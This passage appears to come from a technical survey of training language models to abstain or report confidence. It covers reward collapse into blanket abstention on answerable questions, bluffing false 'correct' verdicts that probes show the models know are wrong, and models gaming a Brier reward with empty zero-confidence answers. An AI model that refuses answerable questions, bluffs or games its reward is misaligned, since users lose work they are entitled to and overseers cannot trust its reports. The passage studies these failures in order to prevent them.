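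The KL penalty pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but it doesn't prevent this, because its pull, β(v − v₀), is inside the bracket and shrinks by the same factor. If a single v controlled all 100 questions and β were 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the pull would balance the reward only at an answer probability of around 10⁻²⁵. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the KL penalty for never answering is also less than 0.1 points per question, while continuing to answer at the original rate would lose about 2 points per question.

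Swapping the two distributions in the KL formula would help. It makes the penalty infinite for a model that never answers and keeps the answer rate above a floor proportional to β. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its choices, does not help because it fades in the same way as the usual KL penalty.

The damage is hard to see in the average training reward. In the example, the reward starts near −2.4 points per question if the model answers everything and reaches −0.02 if the model answers only 1% of questions of each kind. Under the conditions of Che and colleagues' theorem, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The reward curve therefore rises steadily and levels off near zero, which looks like successful training. The best policy would earn only 0.145 points per question, so even the final score is only a weak sign of failure. A developer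 who also plots coverage on questions the model can answer would see the problem at once.

In Che and colleagues' analysis, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, so the model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- The questions share a signal with a limited range, through which the model decides whether to answer.
- Abstaining is an action the model chooses during training.

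Removing any one of them prevents collapse in the class of models they analyse. Their remedy removes the third by having the model always answer and report its confidence.

A model can in principle leave the collapsed state, because the tiny updates that remain slowly push it to favor questions worth answering. The time this takes, however, grows exponentially with the separation it needs between good and bad questions. In one simulation with a penalty of 4.5, the best policy answered 47% of questions, but the trained model still answered none after 10,000 units of training time.

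### How normalization changes the penalty

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation causes a separate problem. Consider a group of G samples in which one answers and the others abstain. The scores are s, 0, …, 0, where s is 1 if the answer is correct and −λ if it is wrong. The mean is s/G and the standard deviation is |s|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

(s − s/G) / (|s|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1).

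The size of s cancels out. In a group of eight, a correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the designer set the penalty at 1 or 100.

If the answer is correct with probability q, its average advantage is proportional to q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive when q exceeds 0.5. The designer's penalty of 4.5 was meant to reward answering only when q exceeds 0.82, but training now behaves as if the penalty were 1. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct loses 0.65 points on average, yet the update still makes the model more likely to give it.

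This happens only when answers are rare, fewer than about one per group. When they are more common and the group is large, the division changes how strongly training shifts the answer rate but not the direction of the shift. For a question with q between 0.5 and 0.82, training therefore lowers the answer rate while the model answers often and raises it once answers are rare. If the question had its own parameter, its answer rate would settle at a level roughly proportional to 1/G. The group size would then determine how often the model answers such questions, and the penalty would have little influence.

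Some implementations discard groups in which every sample has the same score and draw new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent collapse. Each update moves the model further, but filling the batch takes more samples, so the reward still moves the model by the same average amount per sample.

### Collapse in real models

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions with a penalty of 4.5. The model got 80% of the training questions right 15–35% of the time, and the other 20% right at least 90% of the time. It began each reply with one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read its probability of answering exactly. They did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalization could not cause a collapse.

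On 500 easy questions outside the training set, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge.

A control run showed that the cause was the reward's updates on the hard questions. It used the same questions and random choices but removed those updates, keeping the KL penalty on the hard questions. The median answer probability on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout. At the end of the original runs, the reward's gradient on a fixed set of questions was exactly zero, and the KL penalty's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward's gradient was 108 at the same step.

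A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model went differently. When allowed to abstain, the model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, even before training. Its median probability of answering collapsed to about 0.0001 by step 10 and stayed there for about 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many easy questions. Few developers would continue a run for 6,000 steps after it appeared to have finished.

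These runs matter because the proofs do not cover an ordinary language model, in which answers and refusals share all their parameters. Their evidence is limited because Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and because both models come from one family. Nobody has tested whether a model that can phrase its refusals freely collapses in the same way.

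Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that simply rewarding a safe fallback makes training brittle. But they were able to train models that largely kept their problem-solving ability and fell back selectively, without using labels for when to fall back. This kind of training therefore risks collapse, but developers can avoid it.

### Why the ternary reward sometimes works

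The ternary rewards used by Wei and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues both reduced wrong answers without causing blanket abstention. Che and colleagues point out that both set the penalty for wrong answers, λ, to 1. Normalization that resets the penalty to 1 therefore leaves it unchanged. With this penalty, answering every question loses points overall only if average accuracy is below 50%, and accuracy on training data with retrieved documents may well be higher. Before training, for instance, 53% of the answers that Wei and colleagues' Llama model gave with documents were correct.

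The explanation is less convincing for the Qwen model. When it had no documents, only 39% of the answers it gave before training were correct, yet after training it still answered a third of the test questions. If its training questions were as hard as the test questions, the first condition held but the model did not collapse completely. A full language model may separate easy questions from hard ones faster than the simple gate in the theory.

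Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, report another problem with the same reward. They found that models often quickly began abstaining on every question, which they call the "abstention trap". They attribute this to early training, when most of the GRPO groups from which a model learns about abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the mean score is −0.75, so abstaining gets a positive advantage. Even if the model could answer the question correctly, the group does not reinforce a correct answer unless one is sampled.

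Their remedy makes the reward depend on whether any sample in the group is correct. If at least one is, a correct answer earns 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. In the first of two training stages, part of the data uses a plain right-or-wrong reward, which scores wrong answers and abstentions equally, so a group containing only these has no effect on the model. The model can therefore improve its answers before the second stage, which applies the new reward to all the data and turns persistent errors into abstentions.

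The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL cut wrong answers without losing accuracy. This is true relative to the untrained model, but the right-or-wrong reward led to 13.6 more correct answers per 100 questions than KARL did. Compared with the ternary reward, KARL gave 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. KARL compares better on a set of biomedical questions, where that limit is about 3.4 times.

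Some of KARL's extra answers come from a lower threshold for answering. Suppose seven of eight samples answer a question, each with probability q of being correct. If the eighth also answers, it earns 2q − 1 on average. If it abstains, it earns 1 when the other seven are all wrong and −1 otherwise, which averages 2(1 − q)⁷ − 1. Answering therefore earns more when q exceeds (1 − q)⁷, which happens above about 20%, compared with 50% under the ternary reward. KARL's reward thus encourages answers that are much more likely to be wrong than right, which is questionable for medical advice.

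The ternary baseline in this comparison did not collapse completely, since Llama still answered 46% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, which started with fewer correct answers (23.0%), ended up abstaining on 83.0% of questions and getting 11.9% right. These results fit the prediction that weaker models are more at risk, but two models are too few to establish it.

### When a false verdict pays

An error penalty that is too high makes abstention too attractive, and a reward can likewise make a false claim too attractive. Suppose a model must say whether a program has a bug. If it says the program is buggy and gives an input on which it fails, a computer can check the claim, but no set of tests can confirm that a program is correct. If training rewards the answer "correct" whenever the tests find no bug, it also rewards that answer for every buggy program whose bug the tests miss.

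Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, call it a bluff when a model says "correct" about such a program. A bluff pays b for certain. An honest attempt to show the bug pays r with probability p, the model's success rate, and nothing otherwise. The attempt therefore pays more on average when

pr/b > 1.

When b = 0.3, p = 0.735 and r = 0.51, the ratio pr/b is 1.25, and honesty earns more reward than bluffing. If r falls to 0.327, the ratio is 0.8 and bluffing earns more. This is Chow's rule, except that the safe option is a false claim of knowledge.

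They tested the rule on two models that check code, on school maths, and on logic puzzles in which the model must say whether a conclusion follows from given rules. In the puzzles, they rewarded the answer "it follows" even without a valid proof, to imitate the verdict on programs that tests cannot confirm. They counted a run as collapsed if it ended with the model giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where that verdict was right. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also ended mostly honest, which the simple comparison does not predict.

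These experiments subtract the group's average score but do not divide by the standard deviation. For one of their puzzle models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing would move the threshold from about 1 to 0.77. When r is just above b, a group whose attempts all succeed has nearly equal scores, so dividing by their small standard deviation greatly magnifies the push towards honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov have not tested this prediction in training.

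### The race between skill and bluffing

Honest verdicts can survive in runs below the threshold because p changes during training. At first, updates from groups that contain both bluffs and attempts tend to reinforce the bluffs, so attempts become rarer. But among attempts, only successful ones earn reward, so the model also gets better at them. If its success rate rises enough while attempts are still common, honest verdicts begin to earn more reward than bluffs and spread again. If attempts disappear first, the model can no longer improve at them and keeps bluffing.

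To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that replaced the checker with a lottery. The lottery rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, whether or not they were valid. Both gave the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement.

At a ratio of 0.95, honesty in four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85%. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio above 1. Attempting only easier puzzles could also have raised the success rate, but this explained only about 1 point of the 12-point increase in valid attempts in the training samples.

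In a simulation of the race, recovery was uncertain for this model at ratios of about 0.92 to 0.95. The researchers also used the simulation to predict results for a second model on harder puzzles, at a ratio of 0.92, and recorded the prediction before the runs finished. They predicted that each run with the checker had a 4–13% chance of ending at least 60% honest and that every lottery run would collapse. The three runs with the checker ended at 20–47% honest, and the three lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less. Because the prediction was recorded in advance, it is stronger evidence for the theory than a fit to known results would be.

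### A critical penalty for school maths

The same rule predicts when a model will stop answering under an error penalty. Adding λ to all three levels of the ternary reward changes no comparison between them, and gives 1 + λ for a correct answer, λ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Abstaining is now the certain payment, so b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The ratio pr/b equals 1 when p(1 + λ) = λ, that is, when

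λ = p/(1 − p).

Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose answers to the training problems were correct 70.1% of the time. Its critical penalty is therefore 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value and tested the results on 500 new problems. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of these.

| Error penalty | Accuracy needed to break even | Abstention after training |
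|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Its accuracy rose to 77–80% before it stopped answering, short of the required 90%. At a penalty of 2.93, also above the critical value, its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, and it kept answering. The race can therefore keep a model from abstaining needlessly as well as from bluffing, though Bottman and Oblomkov ran no lottery control for maths.

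The penalty affected how often the model answered more than which problems it answered. Below the critical value, the model still answered most of the problems that it solved too rarely to justify answering. At a penalty of 2.93, it was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the others. At 9.38, it was not selective at all.

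### Paying too much for honesty

Rewarding honest verdicts generously, to stay well above the threshold, backfired in the code experiments because the models also had to judge programs without bugs, and training on one kind of program affects verdicts on the other. At the start, updates on correct programs push the model towards calling everything "correct". At a ratio of 1.25, one model's detection of buggy programs fell from 66% to 0% before recovering to 39% by step 100. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, detection rose to 92% in ten steps, but by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy.

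When the reward is very high, updates on buggy programs dominate instead. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements before training that recognition of correct programs would start to decline at a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after training, about as many as before. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, while detecting 93% and 87% of buggy ones. The models trained at a ratio of 3 would have ranked higher on a test that used only buggy programs.

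The researchers therefore suggest starting with a large reward and cutting it once the model's success rate has risen enough to keep pr/b above 1. In a test on the logic puzzles, one model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then for 100 steps at a lower reward that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. It stayed 89–99% honest, while the four runs that used the lower reward from the start fell below 50% before recovering. On the harder puzzles, three runs stayed at least 67% honest after a first phase that rewarded only valid proofs. Three runs without that phase fell to 4–15%.

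KARL's two stages follow a similar order. For a ternary reward, the equivalent would be to start with a low error penalty and raise it as accuracy improves. At 80% accuracy, the penalty could be as high as 0.8/0.2 = 4 without crossing the critical value. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test the schedule on abstention, and they ran most settings only once or twice, with models of at most 3.8 billion parameters.

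### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that has learned to answer "it follows" to every puzzle might have lost the ability to tell which conclusions follow. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the original model's internal activations, before any reinforcement learning, and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one conclusion that followed and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. The collapsed models still represented the difference even though their answers no longer reflected it, which justifies calling their behaviour bluffing.

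The probe would be less useful as a lie detector without adjustment, because training had shifted its scores. At its original cutoff, it classified 55–98% of the false conclusions as true, much as the models themselves did. A developer would have to set a new cutoff using puzzles with known answers. The result comes from one 3-billion-parameter model on a synthetic task, and it does not show that probes would reveal bluffing about open-ended questions.

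## Training a confidence report instead of an abstain action

A model trained to choose between answering and abstaining can end up abstaining on everything. Che and colleagues therefore propose training the model to answer every question and report a confidence between 0 and 1, with a reward that depends on both the answer and the confidence. After training, ordinary software compares the reported confidence with Chow's threshold and shows the user either the answer or "I don't know".

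A model that reports its confidence can serve users with different tolerances for error. If it reports 0.7, software set for an error penalty of 1 (threshold 0.5) shows the answer, and software set for a penalty of 4 (threshold 0.8) withholds it. A model trained to abstain under one penalty would need retraining for the other.

### Why an honest report scores best

A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that reporters get the best score, on average, by stating the true probability. The usual choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score is (Y − c)², where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

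Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of being right. If it reports 0.3, its penalty is 0.49 when right and 0.09 when wrong, an average of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9, its penalty is 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, an average of 0.57. Reporting too low a chance also raises the average penalty, to 0.30 for a report of 0.

In general, with a true chance q, the average score is

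(c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it disappears only when c = q. The second remains even then. It also provides a benchmark, because a model that reports its overall accuracy on every question scores accuracy × (1 − accuracy) without distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones. A model that scores worse than this may still rank its answers usefully, but its confidence reports need correcting before anyone applies a threshold to them.

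### How a model can profit from wrong answers

The leftover term q(1 − q) is zero both when the model is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. If the reward is only 1 − (Y − c)², an attempt with a 30% chance of success and a reported confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while a nonsense answer with a reported confidence of 0 earns 1. On any question that the model gets right less than half the time, even a small drop in accuracy raises its average reward, as long as it reports the drop honestly.

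Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw a model do this. They took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already answered 63% of test questions correctly and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its calibration perfect but reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The remedy is to pay for correct answers as well. With a weight α on correctness, the reward is

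α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)².

A correct answer earns α + 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns 1 − c². Weighting these by q and 1 − q gives an average of

1 + (α − 1)q + 2qc − c².

Differentiating this with respect to the reported confidence c gives 2(q − c), so training pushes the report towards the true chance q whatever α is. Differentiating with respect to q gives α − 1 + 2c, which is the gain from becoming more accurate. This gain is negative if α = 0 and c is below 0.5, but positive for every possible report if α is above 1. The table shows the average reward for an honest report.

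| Chance of being right | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

A weight of exactly 1 is a borderline case. If the model reports a confidence of 0, a correct answer and a wrong one both earn 1, so the reward gives it no incentive to improve on that question. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds 0.0003 to the reward at α = 1 and 0.0103 at α = 2. Che and colleagues therefore require a weight above 1. Damani and colleagues use 1, and prove that an honest model then earns most by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The two results are compatible, but a weight of 1 gives very little incentive to improve on questions that the model almost never gets right.

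Some proper scoring rules make it harder to keep a model from giving up, which here means giving a wrong answer at confidence 0. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. This penalty has no upper limit, so no finite weight on correctness works for every question. With a weight of 1, giving up scores better on average whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which the model sees up to five random draws and guesses the next, with five possible outcomes. With the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer at confidence 0 on nearly every question, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4%. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly less accurate than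 the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%), so the risk depends on how hard the questions are.

### Training models to state their confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes out its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then a confidence level. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation. The training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question requires two specific paragraphs, and the researchers removed one of them from a third of the questions and both from another third.

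The results below are for HotpotQA test questions with both paragraphs present. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. Ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
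|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, and it doesn't need the second large model that the classifier requires. It was less successful at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for reporting 62% on every question. The average probability that the ordinary model gave to the words of its answer had a slightly better ranking score, 0.72, without any confidence training, though those probabilities were far too high. RLCR's confidence reports also depended partly on detecting missing text, since their ranking score was 0.80 on test questions with some of the paragraphs removed.

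Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The gains also vary between models. On HotpotQA with OLMo-2, calibration error was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the right-or-wrong reward. With the newer Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with the right-or-wrong reward. The ranking score was only 0.58 with both models.

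Training with RLCR on 15,000 maths problems gave a calibration error of 0.10, against 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward, with equal accuracy. But here the separate classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR and a clearly better ranking, 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR matched that ranking when the researchers first trained the model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis. This extra stage lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, mainly because the model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

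### Unfamiliar subjects

The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an average calibration error of 0.21 across six datasets unlike its training questions, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but results varied widely between datasets. The last column gives the Brier score of a hypothetical model that reports its true accuracy on the dataset as its confidence for every question.

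| Dataset | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Brier score | Constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
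| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

RLCR clearly beats the constant report only on TriviaQA. The constant report is a hard baseline to beat, because it relies on the model's accuracy on a new subject, which nobody knows in advance. But the comparison shows that the reported confidences are not very informative outside the training data.

The errors also go in opposite directions. Most of the gap must come from reports that are too high on SimpleQA, where the model is usually wrong, and too low on CommonsenseQA, where it is right 91% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, the same software would let through too many invented facts and withhold too many correct answers to easy questions. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers themselves, scoring over 0.7 on four of the six datasets. A developer could therefore use Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' conformal method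 to set a separate threshold for each subject, provided the software can identify each question's subject.

One SimpleQA question asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, which went to Annick Bricaud. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, and its output noted that he was not a well-known figure in oceanography. Software with a 50% confidence threshold would have withheld that name, but without such software the user would still receive an invented answer, accompanied by a low confidence score.

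All these tests use questions with a short answer that a program or a second model can check. A long reply may contain 30 claims, and a reader can't tell from a single confidence level for the whole reply which claims to doubt. LoVeC, a method that *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites, applies reinforcement learning to stated confidence in long-form text.

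### Reading confidence from the model's internal state

Che and colleagues tested their own version on the mixture of mostly hard questions that had led their model to stop answering under an error penalty. They set α to 2 and required an answer to every question. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, computes the confidence from the prompt before the model writes an answer.

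The trainer can adjust the probe by differentiating the Brier score directly. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), when the correct label is available, direct training reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the sampling noise. A model that states its confidence in words instead has to try different numbers and learn from the rewards.

In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage at a threshold of 0.82 rose from 47% to 78–81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The change of design prevented the collapse, but there is much weaker evidence that the model learned to recognise what it doesn't know. If the accuracy and the Brier score cover the same questions, reporting 69% confidence on every question would also have scored about 0.22. The higher coverage may reflect better answers more than a better sense of what the model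 knows. A variant with a different optimiser reached only about 60% coverage and 57% accuracy, and its Brier score stayed near 0.27.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. Again, reporting 94% confidence every time would have given about the same Brier score.

The score has to distinguish a 20% chance from a 70% chance during training, even if the software later checks only whether the confidence is above the threshold. Che and colleagues simulated a Brier score that was flat below a threshold of 0.75. The learned confidence drifted to 0.7499 and stayed there, because nothing pushed it any lower. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the confidence ended above the threshold and the model wrongly answered.

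The grader's errors also affect the confidence report, because the model learns to predict whether the grader will mark its answer correct. Che and colleagues rechecked 3,600 graded answers by hand. On hard questions, their grading program had wrongly rejected correct answers in about 5–13% of cases, often because the wording differed from the reference. A model perfectly calibrated to such a grader would report confidence that is too low.

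Nobody has yet combined the two designs by training verbal confidence with a correctness weight above 1 on questions like these. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test verbal confidence. Of two methods from autumn 2026, *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, while *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* argues that training through words has its own drawbacks and replaces the words with a differentiable readout.

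### Does stated confidence track correctness?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) presents the main objection to relying on a model's stated confidence. Eight models first answered questions and rated their confidence, without knowing what would come next. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a ranking score 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format. The answer's calibrated probability predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

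This gap alone proves little. A perfectly calibrated agent could report 0.6 on half its questions and 0.4 on the rest, and commit to an answer whenever it reports more than 0.5. Its reports would predict its choices perfectly, for a ranking score of 1, but would rank correct answers above wrong ones only 60% of the time, for a score of 0.6. The gap would be 0.4 even though the agent reports its confidence honestly.

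Kumaran recognises this and adds a better test, which removes from stated confidence everything that the answer's probability can explain. If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict nothing. For the four models that do not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the later choice, with a median ranking score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Something other than evidence about the answer therefore affects these models' stated confidence.

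The case is weaker for reasoning models. The test needs a good independent measure of the evidence, and the final answer's probability is a poor measure when the model has already settled on that answer in its reasoning. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than the answer's probability did in four of the seven cases where both were available.

Kumaran also examined the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered and before it was told that it could abstain. A probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with a ranking score of 0.94, but predicted correctness with a score of only 0.66. Some gap is expected, because the choice to abstain depends on the model's own state, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. Two other findings are more informative. The direction in the activations that predicted abstention was almost perpendicular to the one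 that predicted correctness. Shifting the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence, with the part it shared with the answer's probability removed, changed how often the model abstained.

The best reply is that training can change what stated confidence reflects. Kumaran tested released models and suggests that their training may have rewarded a suitable degree of caution without tying it to correctness. RLCR explicitly ties confidence to correctness, and it scored 0.69 at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on HotpotQA, against 0.50 for the right-or-wrong reward. But a model could improve this much while its stated confidence still partly reflects how willing it is to stand by an answer. Running the two-stage test on a model before and after RLCR would show whether the training closes the gap. Until then, a developer who applies a threshold to stated confidence should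 expect some wrong answers to pass because the model is committed to them.

### What is lost when the agent no longer decides to stop

Damani and colleagues point out that requiring an answer keeps training the model on difficult questions. It also lets someone who knows how harmful a mistake would be set the confidence threshold for using an answer, since the model often lacks that information.

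But a confidence number carries less information than a good abstention. A dog owner who forgot to mention the dog's weight would see only "I don't know", whereas Liang and colleagues rewarded explaining what was missing. RLCR's written analysis could in principle include that explanation, but the reward depends only on the answer and the number, so nothing in training makes the analysis useful to a reader.

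The model also has to finish every answer, including those the software will throw away. Davidov and colleagues' method avoids this work by stopping midway.

An agent that acts needs to pause between proposing an action and carrying it out. The operator could then require a confidence of 0.5 before the agent reads a file and 0.999 before it deletes a database, which a single trained habit of abstaining would not allow. Three things make this harder than answering questions. The trainer must be able to tell whether each proposed action was right, which for deletions requires a realistic test environment. Small risks add up over a long task, so even a well-calibrated 99% may be too low for a single step. And the situations that matter most, such as an unexpected credential mismatch, are unlike those in training, and RLCR's confidence reports were least reliable in unfamiliar situations. The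 experiments by Damani and colleagues and Che and colleagues involved only questions, so they do not show how well an agent would report confidence in its actions.

The agent could also use its trained report to decide for itself whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found, by directly altering models' internal confidence, that they already draw on it when making this choice. An agent that could read its own report might choose between asking a question, searching for more information and stopping, which fixed software cannot do well. But if a developer trained that choice with an error penalty, abstaining would again be an action, and the reward could make it too common.

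## How released models abstain

Most of the experiments so far used small models and rewards that the researchers described in full. The models most people use are much larger, and their developers rarely publish how they trained them. Outsiders can still test how often these models abstain and how often they guess.

### Facts a model may not know

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis designed *AA-Omniscience*, a test made up of difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Every question has a correct answer, so any ignorance is due to the model rather than the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention or a partial answer earns 0. The final score is the average multiplied by 100, so a model that always abstains scores 0. This scoring rule is the ternary reward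 with an error penalty of 1.

At the beginning of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Google had at first released Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By 18 November, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon held the top three places in the company's overall index, according to its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The overall index is a poor measure of abstention because *AA-Omniscience* makes up only 15% of it.

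Scores were far lower a year earlier. When the test launched in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13, but only four of 40 models had positive scores, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have outscored the other 36.

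### Knowing more or guessing less

A model can raise its score by learning more facts or by guessing less when it lacks them. To separate the two, Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, the share of all questions the model answered correctly, and a hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or answering in part. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the percentage of questions not answered correctly gives the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

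The table applies this to the published figures, with some rounding. The last column shows the score for the same answers with a 4-point penalty for each wrong one.

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Score | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 | −157 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 0 | −117 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 | −91 |
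| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% | 43 | −23 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 | −20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% | 54 | 39 |

Much of the progress since 2025 has come from models knowing more. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 points more than GPT-5 on the first version of the test, and would still have scored about 41 points more if it had shared GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81%. GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy of any model in April 2026, but bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) called its hallucination rate "shockingly high". Of every 100 questions, the model answered about 37 wrongly and left only 6 without a definite answer.

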